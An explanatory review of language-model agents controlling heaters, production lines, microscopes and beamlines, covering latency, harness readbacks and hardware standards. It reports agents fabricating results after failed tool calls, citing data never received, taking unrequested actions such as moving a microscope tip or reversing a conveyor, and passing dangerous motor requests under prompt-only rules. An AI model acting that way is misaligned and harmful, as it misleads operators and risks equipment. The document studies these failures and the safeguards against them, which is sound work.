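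In one run, the agent had to raise the temperature from 28.4 °C to 31 °C using records of an earlier experiment, but its database query failed. It set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which draws in cooler air at 22.6 °C. It justified these settings with "historical data" that it had never received. Both settings were valid, so the problem was visible only in the trace. A harness could prevent this by keeping the previous setting whenever a required query fails.

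### Tuning a controller that then runs by itself

The model can be slower than the process if it only chooses the three constants of a PID controller. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 200 simulated processes with badly tuned controllers. Half were first-order processes, which have one lag and approach a new level along a simple curve after an initial delay. The other half were second-order, with two lags.

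The model received the current constants, the delay before the process responds, and a description of the response, such as how far it overshot the target. It then proposed new constants, which the team's software tested in a simulation. A proposal succeeded if the process settled within 5% of the target, overshot it by less than 15% and ended with an error below 1%. Otherwise, the model received the result and tried again, with a limit of eight attempts in total.

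| Model | First-order, within eight tries | Second-order, within eight tries | All processes, first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75% | 79% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 89% | 77% | 71.0% |

A fuller description of the response didn't always help, and the best description depends on the process as well as the model. On first-order processes, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 75% to 89% when the prompt contained only the three main figures. On second-order processes, it fell from 79% to 62% when the team kept all the figures but removed the verbal diagnosis.

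Internal model control, a textbook tuning formula, produced less accumulated error than either language model in all four cases the study presents in detail. The formula requires a mathematical model of the process, which the language models did not receive. A plant with a good process model has little reason to ask a language model for the tuning constants, but many plants don't have a process model for every loop, and engineers there often tune by trial and error.

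The speed of the language model hardly matters in this arrangement because the PID controller corrects the simulated process every tenth of a second, whether or not the model replies. But each simulated response lasts 4,000 seconds, so eight full trials on a real process would take almost nine hours, and a bad proposal could spoil the product. When the team gave DeepSeek examples of aggressive tuning, one of its proposals made the process overshoot the target by 46%. This did no harm in a simulation, but Shou and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method is ready for a plant, where measurements are noisy and valves have limits.

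The study also gives the phase margins and crossover frequencies of two loops, which is enough to calculate how much extra delay each could tolerate. The first loop had a margin of 33 degrees at 0.00585 radians per second, so it could tolerate about 98 seconds. After a small model trained for the task tuned the controller, the loop could tolerate 277 seconds. The second loop could initially tolerate more than 15 minutes because its controller barely reacted. Tuning made it much faster and reduced the tolerance to under three minutes. An agent that takes 30 seconds to respond could in principle control either process directly, but the PID controller does so without that delay.

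Tuning a controller before use is safer than changing it during operation. *When control meets large language models* (2026) discusses both methods and recommends changing the controller during operation when the process changes over time, because constants chosen in advance stop working. Shou and colleagues cite a 2026 water tank experiment by Wen, Roberts and colleagues, in which a language model failed to control the tank directly. The model improved the tank's normal response when it adjusted a PID controller instead, but its adjustments became irregular when a sensor's readings slowly drifted. A good controller below the model doesn't fix a bad sensor, because the controller and the model rely on the same reading.

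### Choosing machine functions at the University of Stuttgart

An agent can also issue commands one at a time if each command starts a complete operation that conventional software carries out. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes such a system on a laboratory production line in Stuttgart, with modules for transport, production, testing and storage.

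Software converts the raw signals from the line into short descriptions of events, such as the arrival of a workpiece at a holder. Each agent receives the events for its part of the line and replies with a predefined machine function and a reason for choosing it. Another program maps the function to the right endpoint. For example, when a workpiece reaches a certain holder, the correct function is `RFID_read_workpiece_info()`, which reads the workpiece's electronic tag.

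Xia compared five models on 100 sequences of events, each with one correct command. The percentages imply that 68 were routine and 32 were exceptions, such as a missing part or a failed sensor. The last two columns show results after fine-tuning (further training on examples from the system).

| Model | Routine | Exceptions | Routine, fine-tuned | Exceptions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
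| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 50% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% | 69% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 3% | 99% | 91% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34% | 19% | 61% | 9% |

GPT-4o scored 81% overall. It handled every routine case correctly but got most of the exceptions wrong. Exceptions are the main reason to use a language model, since factories already handle routine cases with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which Xia considers more efficient and reliable for such work.

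In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward. The correct command was to alert a supervisor, but the model ran the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam. An experienced operator might do the same, and human raters gave the model's reasoning three points out of five. But reversing the conveyor could damage a stuck workpiece, and the supervisor would not know about the fault. If the designers want a person to handle every such failure, the harness could block movement commands until someone clears the alarm.

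Fine-tuning helped four of the models a great deal, but the Mistral model got worse at exceptions. Xia warns that fine-tuning changes a model's responses to every input, and recommends it only when the inputs are well known in advance. That condition is hard to meet for exceptions, since the most troublesome ones are missing from the training data. The test scored the commands and the reasons for them but not the response times, so it doesn't show how fast a production line the agents could run.

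### Control, supervision and advice

The model's role largely determines how much its latency matters. In the heater and greenhouse experiments, the model issued each control action, so nothing corrected the process between its replies. This is acceptable only for a process that changes slowly and can safely run on an old setting for a while. Even then, a PID controller is usually better at simply holding a temperature.

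A language model has more time to respond when it supervises a process instead of controlling it directly. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which the model adjusts targets, limits or controller constants every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller keeps the process stable. They treat the model's faults as familiar problems of control over a network. A slow reply counts as a delay, a failed call as a lost message that leaves the last setting in force, and a plausible but wrong output as a disturbance. The process should remain close to its target if the model's errors stay below the size of disturbance that the fast controller can handle.

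Du and Chan offer this as a design template, and they identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the main open problem. The hard part is guaranteeing a limit on the model's errors. If the supervisor sets a target of 95 °C instead of 75 °C, a good PID controller will bring the process to 95 °C. The targets therefore need limits outside the model, like those on the accelerator channels. Keeping the last setting after a failed call isn't always safe either. If the model's server goes down while a heater is warming a cold tank at full power, the heater shouldn't stay at full power.

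*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a system for managing computing resources that limits the model's involvement further. The model writes one configuration for each request, and a deterministic controller then makes all the decisions. This removes the model's latency from the loop, but feedback is slower because the model learns only from the outcome of the whole run.

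When a language model acts only as an adviser, a person makes the decision. In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026) propose combining a language model with an operator and a model predictive controller, which uses a mathematical model to plan its moves. They note that such controllers often require more expertise than a typical plant operator has. The team, from Brigham Young University and the drug company Takeda, demonstrates the idea on the same type of heater kit as the one at Imperial College.

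When an agent only advises, the operator's checking time adds to the model's response time. If the agent takes 30 seconds and the operator needs two minutes to check its proposal, the total delay is 150 seconds. To remain stable with that delay, a loop with a 60-degree phase margin would need a crossover frequency below 0.007 radians per second, which corresponds to a cycle of about 15 minutes. An operator who approves proposals without reading them is faster but provides little protection. Advice is therefore better suited to choosing a new target or planning a repair than to correcting a disturbance.

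### Official guidance and experience in plants

Government guidance also favors keeping language models away from direct control. On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, for example in power stations and water treatment plants.

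The guidance warns that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property, so the second warning covers an emergency shutdown but doesn't rule out every use of a language model to adjust a machine.

For other control tasks, CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and latency. It says language models typically work in a company's business layers, possibly on data exported from the plant, while predictive machine-learning models work closer to the equipment. It prefers systems that send data out of the plant's network to ones that give the AI permanent access to that network.

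The guidance also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return an AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set the thresholds for this switch in advance, such as a minimum level of performance. Manual operation is a fallback only if staff still know how to run the plant, and the guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. It recommends testing the AI on separate equipment first and logging its actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from those of a person or another program.

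This advice is voluntary. It is sensible but general, and it gives no maximum delay or error rate for any type of process, so engineers still have to work out these limits for each loop.

There is little public evidence of how language models perform in working plants. The control experiments by Vyas, Rasheed, Shou and Xia all used simulations or laboratory equipment. Ren and colleagues find that agents are still limited in core tasks such as process control. No well-documented case from 2026 shows a language model directly controlling a production process over a long period, or causing an accident in one. The lack of known accidents is weak evidence of safety if few plants let a model issue commands, and companies may not publish their failures.

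### Faster and local models

Latency may be a temporary problem. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o models in these experiments are old, and the heater agent made several calls to a remote server for each decision. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) gives typical response times of 200 milliseconds to several seconds for models with 30 to 70 billion parameters on a single high-end graphics processor, and smaller models can be faster. With a 60-degree phase margin, a delay of 0.2 seconds allows a crossover frequency of about 5 radians per second, 150 times the limit for a 30-second agent. Many temperature and level controls operate below that frequency.

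This argument is largely right about speed, and a small local model can also be accurate if its task is narrow. Shou and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to tune PID controllers. Before training, it mostly copied constants from the examples in its prompt. Training raised its first-try success rate from 15.5% to 94.0%, well above the rates of the two large models, and it runs on one graphics processor.

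However, running a model locally doesn't guarantee a quick or correct answer. In the planning test at Imperial College, the local Llama model was slower and less accurate than OpenAI's remote ones. A fast model that needs five attempts may also take longer than a slow one that succeeds on its first. Some control loops in mobile networks run every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and even a 200-millisecond reply is too slow for the faster ones.

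A model can save time by scoring a fixed list of options, as Trail does in smart homes. The robot controller in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* scores predefined task phases in a single pass, while a written answer takes an estimated 10 to 20 times as long. Scoring a fixed list gives up some of the flexibility that distinguishes the model from a conventional controller.

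The same study simulated a chip that runs both a language model and the robot's motor control. The motor control missed 74% of its deadlines because it had to wait for the model's long calculations to finish. Faster memory reduced the miss rate only to 72%. A plant that runs both on one chip would need to let the controller interrupt the model, even if the model is fast on average.

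## Microscopes and beamlines where a command may not have its intended effect

An agent controlling a heater can check whether a command worked by rereading the temperature, but some scientific instruments have no sensor for the part that a command changes. In a scanning tunneling microscope (STM), which images surfaces atom by atom, that part is the end of the tip. Operators reshape it with commands whose outcome they can't predict, then must infer the result from the next image. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this job to language-model agents on a microscope at Boston College.

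### A tip that nobody can see

An STM holds a metal needle less than a nanometer above a conducting surface and applies a voltage, so that a small current crosses the gap. The current $I$ falls steeply with the distance $d$:

$$I \propto e^{-2\kappa d}$$

For typical metals, $\kappa$ is about 11 per nanometer, so each additional 0.1 nm cuts the current to about a ninth. If one atom at the end of the needle sticks out 0.1 nm further than its neighbors, it carries most of the current, and the image can show individual atoms. If two atoms stick out equally far, which operators call a double tip, every feature on the surface appears twice.

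Laboratories can prepare a tip that ends in a single atom, but contact with the surface routinely damages it during use. Rashidi and Wolkow (2018) report in *Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy in-situ Tip Conditioning through Machine Learning* that restoring the tip usually takes more of an operator's time than anything else. Operators send a short voltage pulse through the tip or press it gently into the sample, and typically have to repeat this many times.

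The microscope's API reports the voltage, the target current and the scanned area, but not the arrangement of the atoms at the end of the tip. An image is only indirect evidence of that arrangement, because it depends on both the tip and the surface. For example, streaks can come from loose debris or an unstable tip, and paired bumps can come from a double tip or real pairs of atoms.

A voltage pulse rearranges atoms whose starting positions nobody knows. It can sharpen the tip, blunt it or attach a cluster of atoms to it. In one of Cheng's runs, the agent applied two identical pulses of 5 V for 1 ms. The first left the tip with several competing ends, and the second sharpened it. The tip was in a different state before each pulse, so the different results don't show that the process is random. But an operator who can't see the starting state can't predict the result, whether or not the process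 is random.

Researchers automated the reconditioning of microscope tips before language models could do it. Rashidi and Wolkow trained a neural network on about 3,500 images of a known defect on silicon. It recognized a degraded tip in 97% of test cases, and in more than 99% when it took a majority vote over several defects. Their program pressed the tip into the surface until the network classified it as sharp, which took four attempts in one demonstration. *Automated and Autonomous Experiment in Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2021) describes a program that learned by trial and error and did about 28% better than choosing actions at random, which is roughly what human operators do.

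Cheng and colleagues' argument that a scripted sequence can't cope with such unpredictable outcomes applies to a fixed list of commands, but not to Rashidi and Wolkow's loop, which checks and repeats. A language model is more useful if it can work on a surface for which nobody has thousands of labeled images, or respond when something other than the tip goes wrong.

### One command and its readback

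The team connected the models to the microscope through a harness called Quailbot. A person first prepares a workspace, a file that lists the settings the agent may read or change and the actions it may take. For each of these capabilities, the workspace also names linked observables, the measurements the harness should take after the command. According to *Quailbot*, the software page for an earlier version, people add capabilities only in a separate calibration step, so the agent can't invent a command during a run.

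The agent has four tools, which read a value, set it, ramp it in steps or start a named action. Suppose it wants to apply a 5 V pulse:

1. The agent selects the pulse action and supplies the voltage and duration.
2. The harness checks the call against the workspace. It rejects all state-changing calls unless the operator has enabled them, and it logs each rejection.
3. If the call passes, the harness sends the command to the microscope's controller and receives the result.
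4. The harness takes the linked measurements, such as the live image.
5. It adds the arguments, the result and the measurements to the log, and gives the result and measurements to the model before its next turn.

Here the operator approves a set of capabilities in advance, rather than approving every write as at the Advanced Light Source. The harness checks the effect of every command, so the agent doesn't have to remember to do it. If a linked measurement fails, the log records the failure.

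The choice of measurement affects whether an agent can tell what a command did. The agent applied both 5 V pulses at a corner 216 nm away from the area it was imaging, then moved the tip back and scanned the area again. The controller could confirm immediately that it had sent the pulse, but only the later scan showed what had happened to the tip.

The team also trained the agent before the main runs. A human operator taught it to pulse the tip, to "shake" it by repeatedly tapping the surface, and to tell dirt from a bad tip. At first the agent had to ask permission before each action. It stored what it learned as written notes, which had 40 entries by the end of the experiments. The operator still had to correct it during its graduation run, when it used the ramp tool to reach the amplitude for shaking. The ramp made each shake far longer than the agent had planned, which was not obvious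 from the readbacks.

### Two runs from the launch prompt

After this training, the agents completed two runs without any human message between the launch prompt and their final report. In each run, they had to produce a tip that could show the regular grid of atoms in an iron telluride crystal at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero.

Before the first run, the team deliberately spoiled the tip. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, shook it using a tenth of the feedback gain the operator had taught it. When a partial image showed a bump rising toward the tip, the agent withdrew the tip. It later found a triangular piece of debris where it had expected a clean area, so it lengthened its next move by half, to 3,000 motor steps. It produced a clear image of the lattice after 70.8 minutes.

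The second run used Claude Opus 5 and a different tip. The motor that moves the tip between distant areas had jammed, and the launch prompt included this information. The agent finished after 116 minutes of active operation.

A human expert checked the final images instead of relying on the agents' reports, and accepted both. The team also calculated a contrast score called BraggZ. A Fourier transform converts the repeating lattice into four bright peaks, and the score compares the strength $S_i$ of each peak with the median background $B$ and its typical deviation $D$:

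$$\text{BraggZ} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{S_i - B}{D}$$

If the background is 10, the deviation 0.5 and each peak 50, the score is 80. The first run raised the score from 20.7 to 295.4, and the second ended at 79.5. Across all runs, starting images scored between 20.7 and 41.6, and the images that the expert accepted from agents scored between 79.5 and 295.4. Three runs that ended without a reported success scored between 19.0 and 25.7.

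The accepted images are clearly better, but the score depends on the whole image, not only the tip. Cheng and colleagues attribute the second run's lower score to a stronger background, and they did not use any score as a threshold for success. Two completed runs on one microscope and one material are not enough to establish a success rate, but they do show that current models can carry out a long task with uncertain steps if the harness returns the right measurements.

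The second tip was also spin-polarized, so it was sensitive to magnetism as well as to the positions of atoms. Some experiments need such tips. The agent had not been trying to make one, so this single lucky result is little evidence that it could do so on request.

### The bent tip, the dirty surface and the jammed motor

In another test, the operator bent a tip and loaded it without telling the agent. The agent first reported that it could see the lattice, but the operator disagreed after looking at the image. The agent later achieved a stable tip on a clean area, but the lattice still wasn't visible. The current also kept jumping to 3 nanoamperes, normally a sign that the tip is touching the surface, even where the surface was smooth. The agent noticed the contradiction and proposed that a second part of the tip was carrying current. It tried every procedure it had and then stopped, without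 suggesting that the tip was bent.

The agent's main problem was that it had no image from an ordinary optical microscope, where a bend is easy to see. The human operator who took over could not resolve the full lattice either, and reached a score of 46.0. A second point of contact was a reasonable guess, since bending can bring another part of the needle close to the surface. It was also useful that the agent stopped, because more pulses could not have straightened the tip.

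The operator then fitted a straight tip and started a new run. The agent judged that the tip had improved, but every area it could reach was dirty. After 222 minutes, it stopped and recommended replacing or mechanically reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder 120 degrees by hand, which exposed a new region. The agent succeeded 29 minutes later with one mild shake and no pulses.

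No software command could turn the holder, so the agent lacked a control. But its recommendation was probably wrong as well, since the tip may have been nearly ready all along. Bayes' rule shows why more images of the dirty region would not have helped much:

$$\frac{P(\text{good tip}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{bad tip}\mid\text{image})}
= \frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{good tip})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{bad tip})}
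\times \frac{P(\text{good tip})}{P(\text{bad tip})}$$

If a good tip shows the lattice in 90% of images of a clean surface and a bad tip shows it in 5%, one image with a lattice multiplies the odds that the tip is good by 18. On a dirty surface, the figures might be 2% and 1%. An image without a lattice then multiplies the odds by 98/99, which barely changes them. An agent that sees no lattice on a dirty surface should report that it can't judge the tip, instead of recommending a new one.

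The jammed motor is harder to classify. Nobody told the agent when the motor first jammed. The agent noticed that something was wrong, guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, and ordered longer moves. It later realized that its record showed how many steps it had commanded, not how far the motor had moved.

The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 V. The team had disabled software control of this voltage for safety. The agent ordered three moves of 2,000 steps each, but the same surface defects were still in view afterwards. From their positions, the team later measured that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nm, about an eighth of the width of a 50 nm image. The agent still eventually delivered a tip that passed the expert's check.

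The motor had no position readback, but the team calculated the displacement from live scans, so analyzing images during the run could probably have revealed the jam. The EAA agent's software already measures the shift between successive X-ray images automatically. A similar tool here could have reported a movement of 6.5 nm after 6,000 steps. The tool would work only if the old and new images overlapped, but an overlap after thousands of steps is a strong sign that the motor is stuck.

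The smaller GPT-5.4 mini received the same launch prompt as Claude Opus 5, including the warning about the jam. Opus moved the motor by 300, 500, 200 and 200 steps and checked the result each time. GPT-5.4 mini started with moves of 200 and 500 steps, then repeatedly ordered moves of 1,000 to 3,000. Its log shows no other change in response to the jam, and it never delivered a usable tip.

This is the clearest example of poor inference, because another model succeeded with the same warning and tools. However, the comparison covers only one run of each model, and the condition of the tip and surface may have differed between runs. Long moves alone don't explain the failure, since the agent that ordered three moves of 2,000 steps eventually succeeded.

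### Reports of calculations that never ran

The jammed motor received its commands, but an agent can also report the result of a command that never left the computer. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an agent that analyzes X-ray data at the Advanced Photon Source.

The experimental stations at this facility are called beamlines. When X-rays pass through a powdered crystal, they form rings on a detector. Software uses the rings from a known material to calculate the detector's distance and position, then converts later images into curves that scientists can interpret. APEXA is a single agent that runs these steps with 61 tools.

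The laboratory accesses the models through a gateway, a server that forwards messages between the agent and the model providers. This gateway could drop a tool call without reporting an error, and the model would then continue as if the call had succeeded. When the team asked the models to compare two calibrations, models produced a table of detector positions, file sizes and a verdict that the two files were identical, even though the commands had never run and the files didn't exist.

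Tripathi and colleagues added a check in ordinary software. If a reply contains the text of a tool call but no tool ran on that turn, the harness withholds the answer, notifies the model of the problem and makes it try again. After repeated failures, the harness reports that nothing ran. The models write tool calls in different formats, so the software that reads them accepts several. Otherwise, it might miss a call written in an unfamiliar format.

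This check would not catch a model that invents a result without attempting a call, because the reply would contain no call text. APEXA can catch some of these cases by checking where an input came from. In one run, the agent needed a crystal structure file but couldn't download it. No earlier tool call had returned a path to the file, so APEXA reported the missing input and did not start the calculation.

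The paper doesn't report how often models invented results or how often the check stopped them. An audit in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found the same problem elsewhere. A program searched stored answers for claims that a calculation had been run, and it flagged 26. Two automated judges and two experts reviewed these and confirmed ten as fabrications. The program searched only for certain wording, so ten is a minimum.

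Models are much less likely to make things up when a failed tool returns an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only by using a tool, and made every tool call fail. When the tool returned an error, the model never invented an answer or a false excuse. When the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value, it did one or the other 45.3% of the time. The rate was 18.6% for outdated or unavailable values and 8.1% for empty results. Requiring the model to state first whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

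Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, but with any model, a tool that reads a motor position should return an error when the reading is empty or too old, rather than returning "ok" with whatever value it has.

### Checking the answer against the record

The general solution is to check the agent's answer against the trace, which the harness produces, not the model. The harness numbers the record of each call. If the agent reports a detector distance of 895.80 mm, it must cite the number of the call that returned that value. Ordinary software then looks up the record, confirms that the call succeeded, and compares the reported distance with the output.

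*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) tested signed receipts for tool calls. The harness signs the record of each call with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call it didn't make. Basu planted errors in otherwise correct answers, and the system detected 94.2% of references to calls that never happened and 87.6% of misreported counts. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Errors that models make by themselves may be harder to detect than planted ones.

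A receipt doesn't show that the tool's output is correct. Tripathi and colleagues give the example of a fitting program that needs a starting value. If the program can only find solutions close to that value, it may report success and return nearly the same number it received. The record would then match the agent's answer, although the measurement had contributed almost nothing to it.

Calibration results need a separate check. APEXA checked whether its calibrations were within physically plausible limits and rejected two with shifted or negative beam centers. In the valid ones, the calculated detector distance was stable to within 0.02 mm. Two different reference materials gave distances that agreed to within 0.03 mm, which is better evidence of a correct calibration than the successful completion of either program run.

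APEXA can also move motors, and Tripathi and colleagues tested its safety rules with 50 dangerous requests on each of four models, using a simulated controller. When the rules were only in the prompt, 15 of 200 trials produced an unsafe command, but none did when the rules were in code between the model and the motor. Of the 15 unsafe commands, nine were single moves over too large a distance and four were moves to positions out of range. The code's success was almost guaranteed, since it blocks exactly the violations in the test. The test also doesn't measure how often the code would block a large move that a scientist needs, because every request in it should have been refused.

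### Departures from instructions on an atomic force microscope

A complete record can also contain an action that nobody requested. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) found this using AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks on a real atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever.

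The 100 tasks range from changing a setting to taking an image and calculating the friction from it. Sixty-nine need more than one tool, and 44 count as advanced. A planner passes each task to one agent that controls the microscope or to another that analyzes images. The control agent looks up the documentation and writes Python code, with up to 20 attempts to correct errors. Each model ran every task three times, and a task counted as a success only if all three runs succeeded.

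GPT-4o did best, with 65%, and GPT-3.5 got about 33%. GPT-4o failed 29% of its individual attempts. If these failures had been independent, it would have succeeded three times on only $0.71^3$, or 36%, of the tasks. It must therefore have failed many of the same tasks repeatedly, so running it again would not have helped much.

Most of GPT-4o's failures were code errors, which occurred in 21.7% of all attempts. In another 5.7%, it departed from its instructions. In one case the user asked it only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip, which can damage the tip or the sample. Mandal and colleagues call this behavior "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models may act from memory instead of following the request, though the logs of the extra actions don't show their cause.

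The team's main safeguard was to withhold documentation for critical operations, such as aligning the laser. Moving the tip was a general operation, so the agent had instructions for it. Withholding documentation also doesn't block a command that the model already knows or guesses. A workspace like Quailbot's could allow a cantilever change and reject all tip movements during that task. An automatic readback would only have confirmed that the tip had moved as commanded.

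Nobody appears to have published AFMBench scores for newer models. The closest comparison is *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026). Its two authors work for Zeiss, which makes the X-ray microscopes they studied. They ran 53 tests with five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, mostly on a simulator. Many single actions, such as moving an axis, succeeded with almost every working setup, but several long workflows failed with most of them. The tasks and scoring differ from AFMBench, so we can't compare the results to measure how much the models improved.

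The Zeiss agents used tested tools instead of writing their own code, as the earlier agents had. On a real microscope, they positioned a plastic test object 29 mm wide, measured it, scanned it and counted its internal defects. Movement and geometric measurements were more reliable than the defect count, which required the agent to write new code each time.

Results differ on whether splitting the work between agents helps. On ten AFMBench questions, GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time with separate agents and 58% with one. Johnson and Abshire ran many more trials and found no consistent advantage. Their two-agent systems used more tokens and more often exceeded the limits on time or calls, which the researchers connect with agents continuing to act after finishing the task.

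Knowing about microscopes doesn't guarantee that a model can operate one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led earlier question-answering tests about materials but did worse than GPT-4o on AFMBench. *SPM-Bench* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions drawn from research on scanning probe microscopy, so a high score on it doesn't guarantee that a model can operate a microscope either. Even practical tests are a poor guide to how an agent will do on other tasks. Johnson and Abshire trained a program to predict from an agent's setup whether it would pass a new task, and the program did little better than guessing. A laboratory therefore has to test an agent on the tasks it will perform there.

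### What a readback can establish

Different records answer different questions about a command, and an agent can have a correct answer to one and none to the next:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's record of a call | The tool ran and returned this output | Whether the machine responded |
| The controller's readback | The controller reports this value | Whether the value matches the physical state |
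| A separate measurement, such as a new image | A change in what the sensor measures | Which of several causes produced it |

The microscope in *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) images magnetic patterns and has control software but no API. The agent replays recorded mouse movements and keystrokes with new values, and another program reads the text on the screen to check the result. This catches a click that missed its button. But if the screen shows only the requested magnetic field, verifying the actual field requires a field sensor or a change in the image.

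An automatic readback is most useful when engineers take the same measurement before and after the command, allow time for the effect to appear, and record failed readings as failures. A single image taken after a pulse can show that the tip is bad, but not whether the pulse made it worse. Engineers can tell by comparing that image with one taken before the pulse, as long as both show the same area and the surface hasn't changed.

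If two conditions produce the same readings on every sensor the agent has, taking more readings won't distinguish them. Cheng and colleagues therefore conclude that some instruments need new sensors or motors before agents can run them alone, and that a common interface such as the Model Hardware Standard can give agents access only to the hardware an instrument already has. A camera in the loading chamber could have shown the bent tip before the run started, but not the last few atoms at the tip's end. To check those, the agent would still have to rely on images of a surface it knows to be clean.

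## Standards that describe devices to language models

The microscope agents at Boston College used a prepared workspace file, the accelerator agents used a channel database, and the optical agent used 64 tool descriptions. Each team described its equipment in its own format, so a laboratory that buys the same equipment may have to write a new description from scratch. Several proposals from 2026 would give each device a standard description that any agent can use.

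### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on August 27, 2026, as a research preview for selected laboratories and manufacturers. It began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research center in Virginia. The standard works with any company's language models.

Each device gets an MHS driver, a program that translates between a computer and the hardware. The driver has a few basic commands, such as "read", which might return a temperature, and "write", which might change the target temperature. It also makes the device discoverable on the network in a standard format. An agent can issue the commands through MCP, from a command line or in a program that it writes. If a task is too fast or too long for the model to direct step by step, the agent can run a script that chains commands for several devices.

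The driver also stores facts that an agent couldn't learn from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write these facts in plain language in the driver's tags, or an agent interviews them about their equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Devices can also declare emergency stops and interlocks, which block an action under unsafe conditions. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), MHS enforces the safety limits, emergency stops and interlocks at the hardware interface, independently of the model.

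A common interface saves the most work when many devices have to cooperate. One microscope setup at Janelia needed seven programs from different vendors, as noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a software company's summary of the early tests, reports. If every pair of $n$ programs needs its own connection, the number of connections is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 21 for seven programs. With a common interface, seven drivers are enough. Anthropic estimates that MHS cuts the setup of a laboratory's equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Carnegie Mellon University's test supports the "hours". The team there wrote the drivers and coordinating software for a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras in about eight hours. The plate reader had only an on-screen interface. MHS doesn't yet support hardware without a programming interface, so the team presumably had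 to build a workaround first.

At launch, most of the companies that Anthropic lists were still developing or considering support. Tecan was adding support to its liquid handlers, and Hugging Face to LeRobot, its robotics library. Raspberry Pi had successfully tested a camera driver, QIAGEN had a working prototype, Universal Robots planned support, and the instrument maker Danaher was exploring uses. In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026), Alek Kemeny of Anthropic said the company is also working with manufacturers on new devices that come with MHS installed.

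Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview. On August 29, noze found no public specification, license, written security model or test suite for checking whether a driver follows the standard. Without these, outside engineers can't check which fields a driver must contain or how it enforces its limits.

### What the first tests measured

The most detailed results come from QuEra, which builds quantum computers that control atoms with lasers. Each laser must stay locked to an exact frequency. If it loses the lock, the computer stops, and an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock. Claude used MHS to try out recovery procedures on a test laser, read the results and write a recovery program. The team then tested this program 100 times against each of seven kinds of disturbance. It restored the lock in 695 of the 700 trials and took about 14 seconds at most.

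No language model ran during those trials, so the 99.3% measures how well a finished script worked, not how well an agent operates a laser. The result is good evidence for letting an agent develop code on test equipment before anyone depends on that code. QuEra's earlier handwritten script had worked 58% of the time, according to noze. But QuEra's engineers reviewed every step of Claude's work, and the laser specialist more than once stopped it from pursuing results that only looked right. QuEra doesn't report how Claude would have done with an ordinary instrument library, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from MHS.

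After a disturbance, the laser can settle at a wrong frequency and still look locked. The program therefore reports success only if the lock signal is good and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength. In the five failed trials, it correctly reported that it had not restored the lock. If the driver had exposed only the lock signal, the program could not have detected a wrong frequency.

The Carnegie Mellon team tested the safety checks by creating six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, even if the six were a random sample of possible faults. They were probably easier to detect than a random sample, since a camera or a status signal can reveal each of them.

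Genentech, a biotechnology company, had Claude coordinate a protein measurement in which bubbles in the samples caused errors. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, reports that Claude mistook the errors for software failures and retried in the same well, which stirred the liquid again and produced more foam. Once a person explained the cause, Claude moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run. Anthropic describes the reference file as containing "everything it needs to know to operate the device", but here the agent lacked a fact that any technician would know.

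### A protocol for very small controllers

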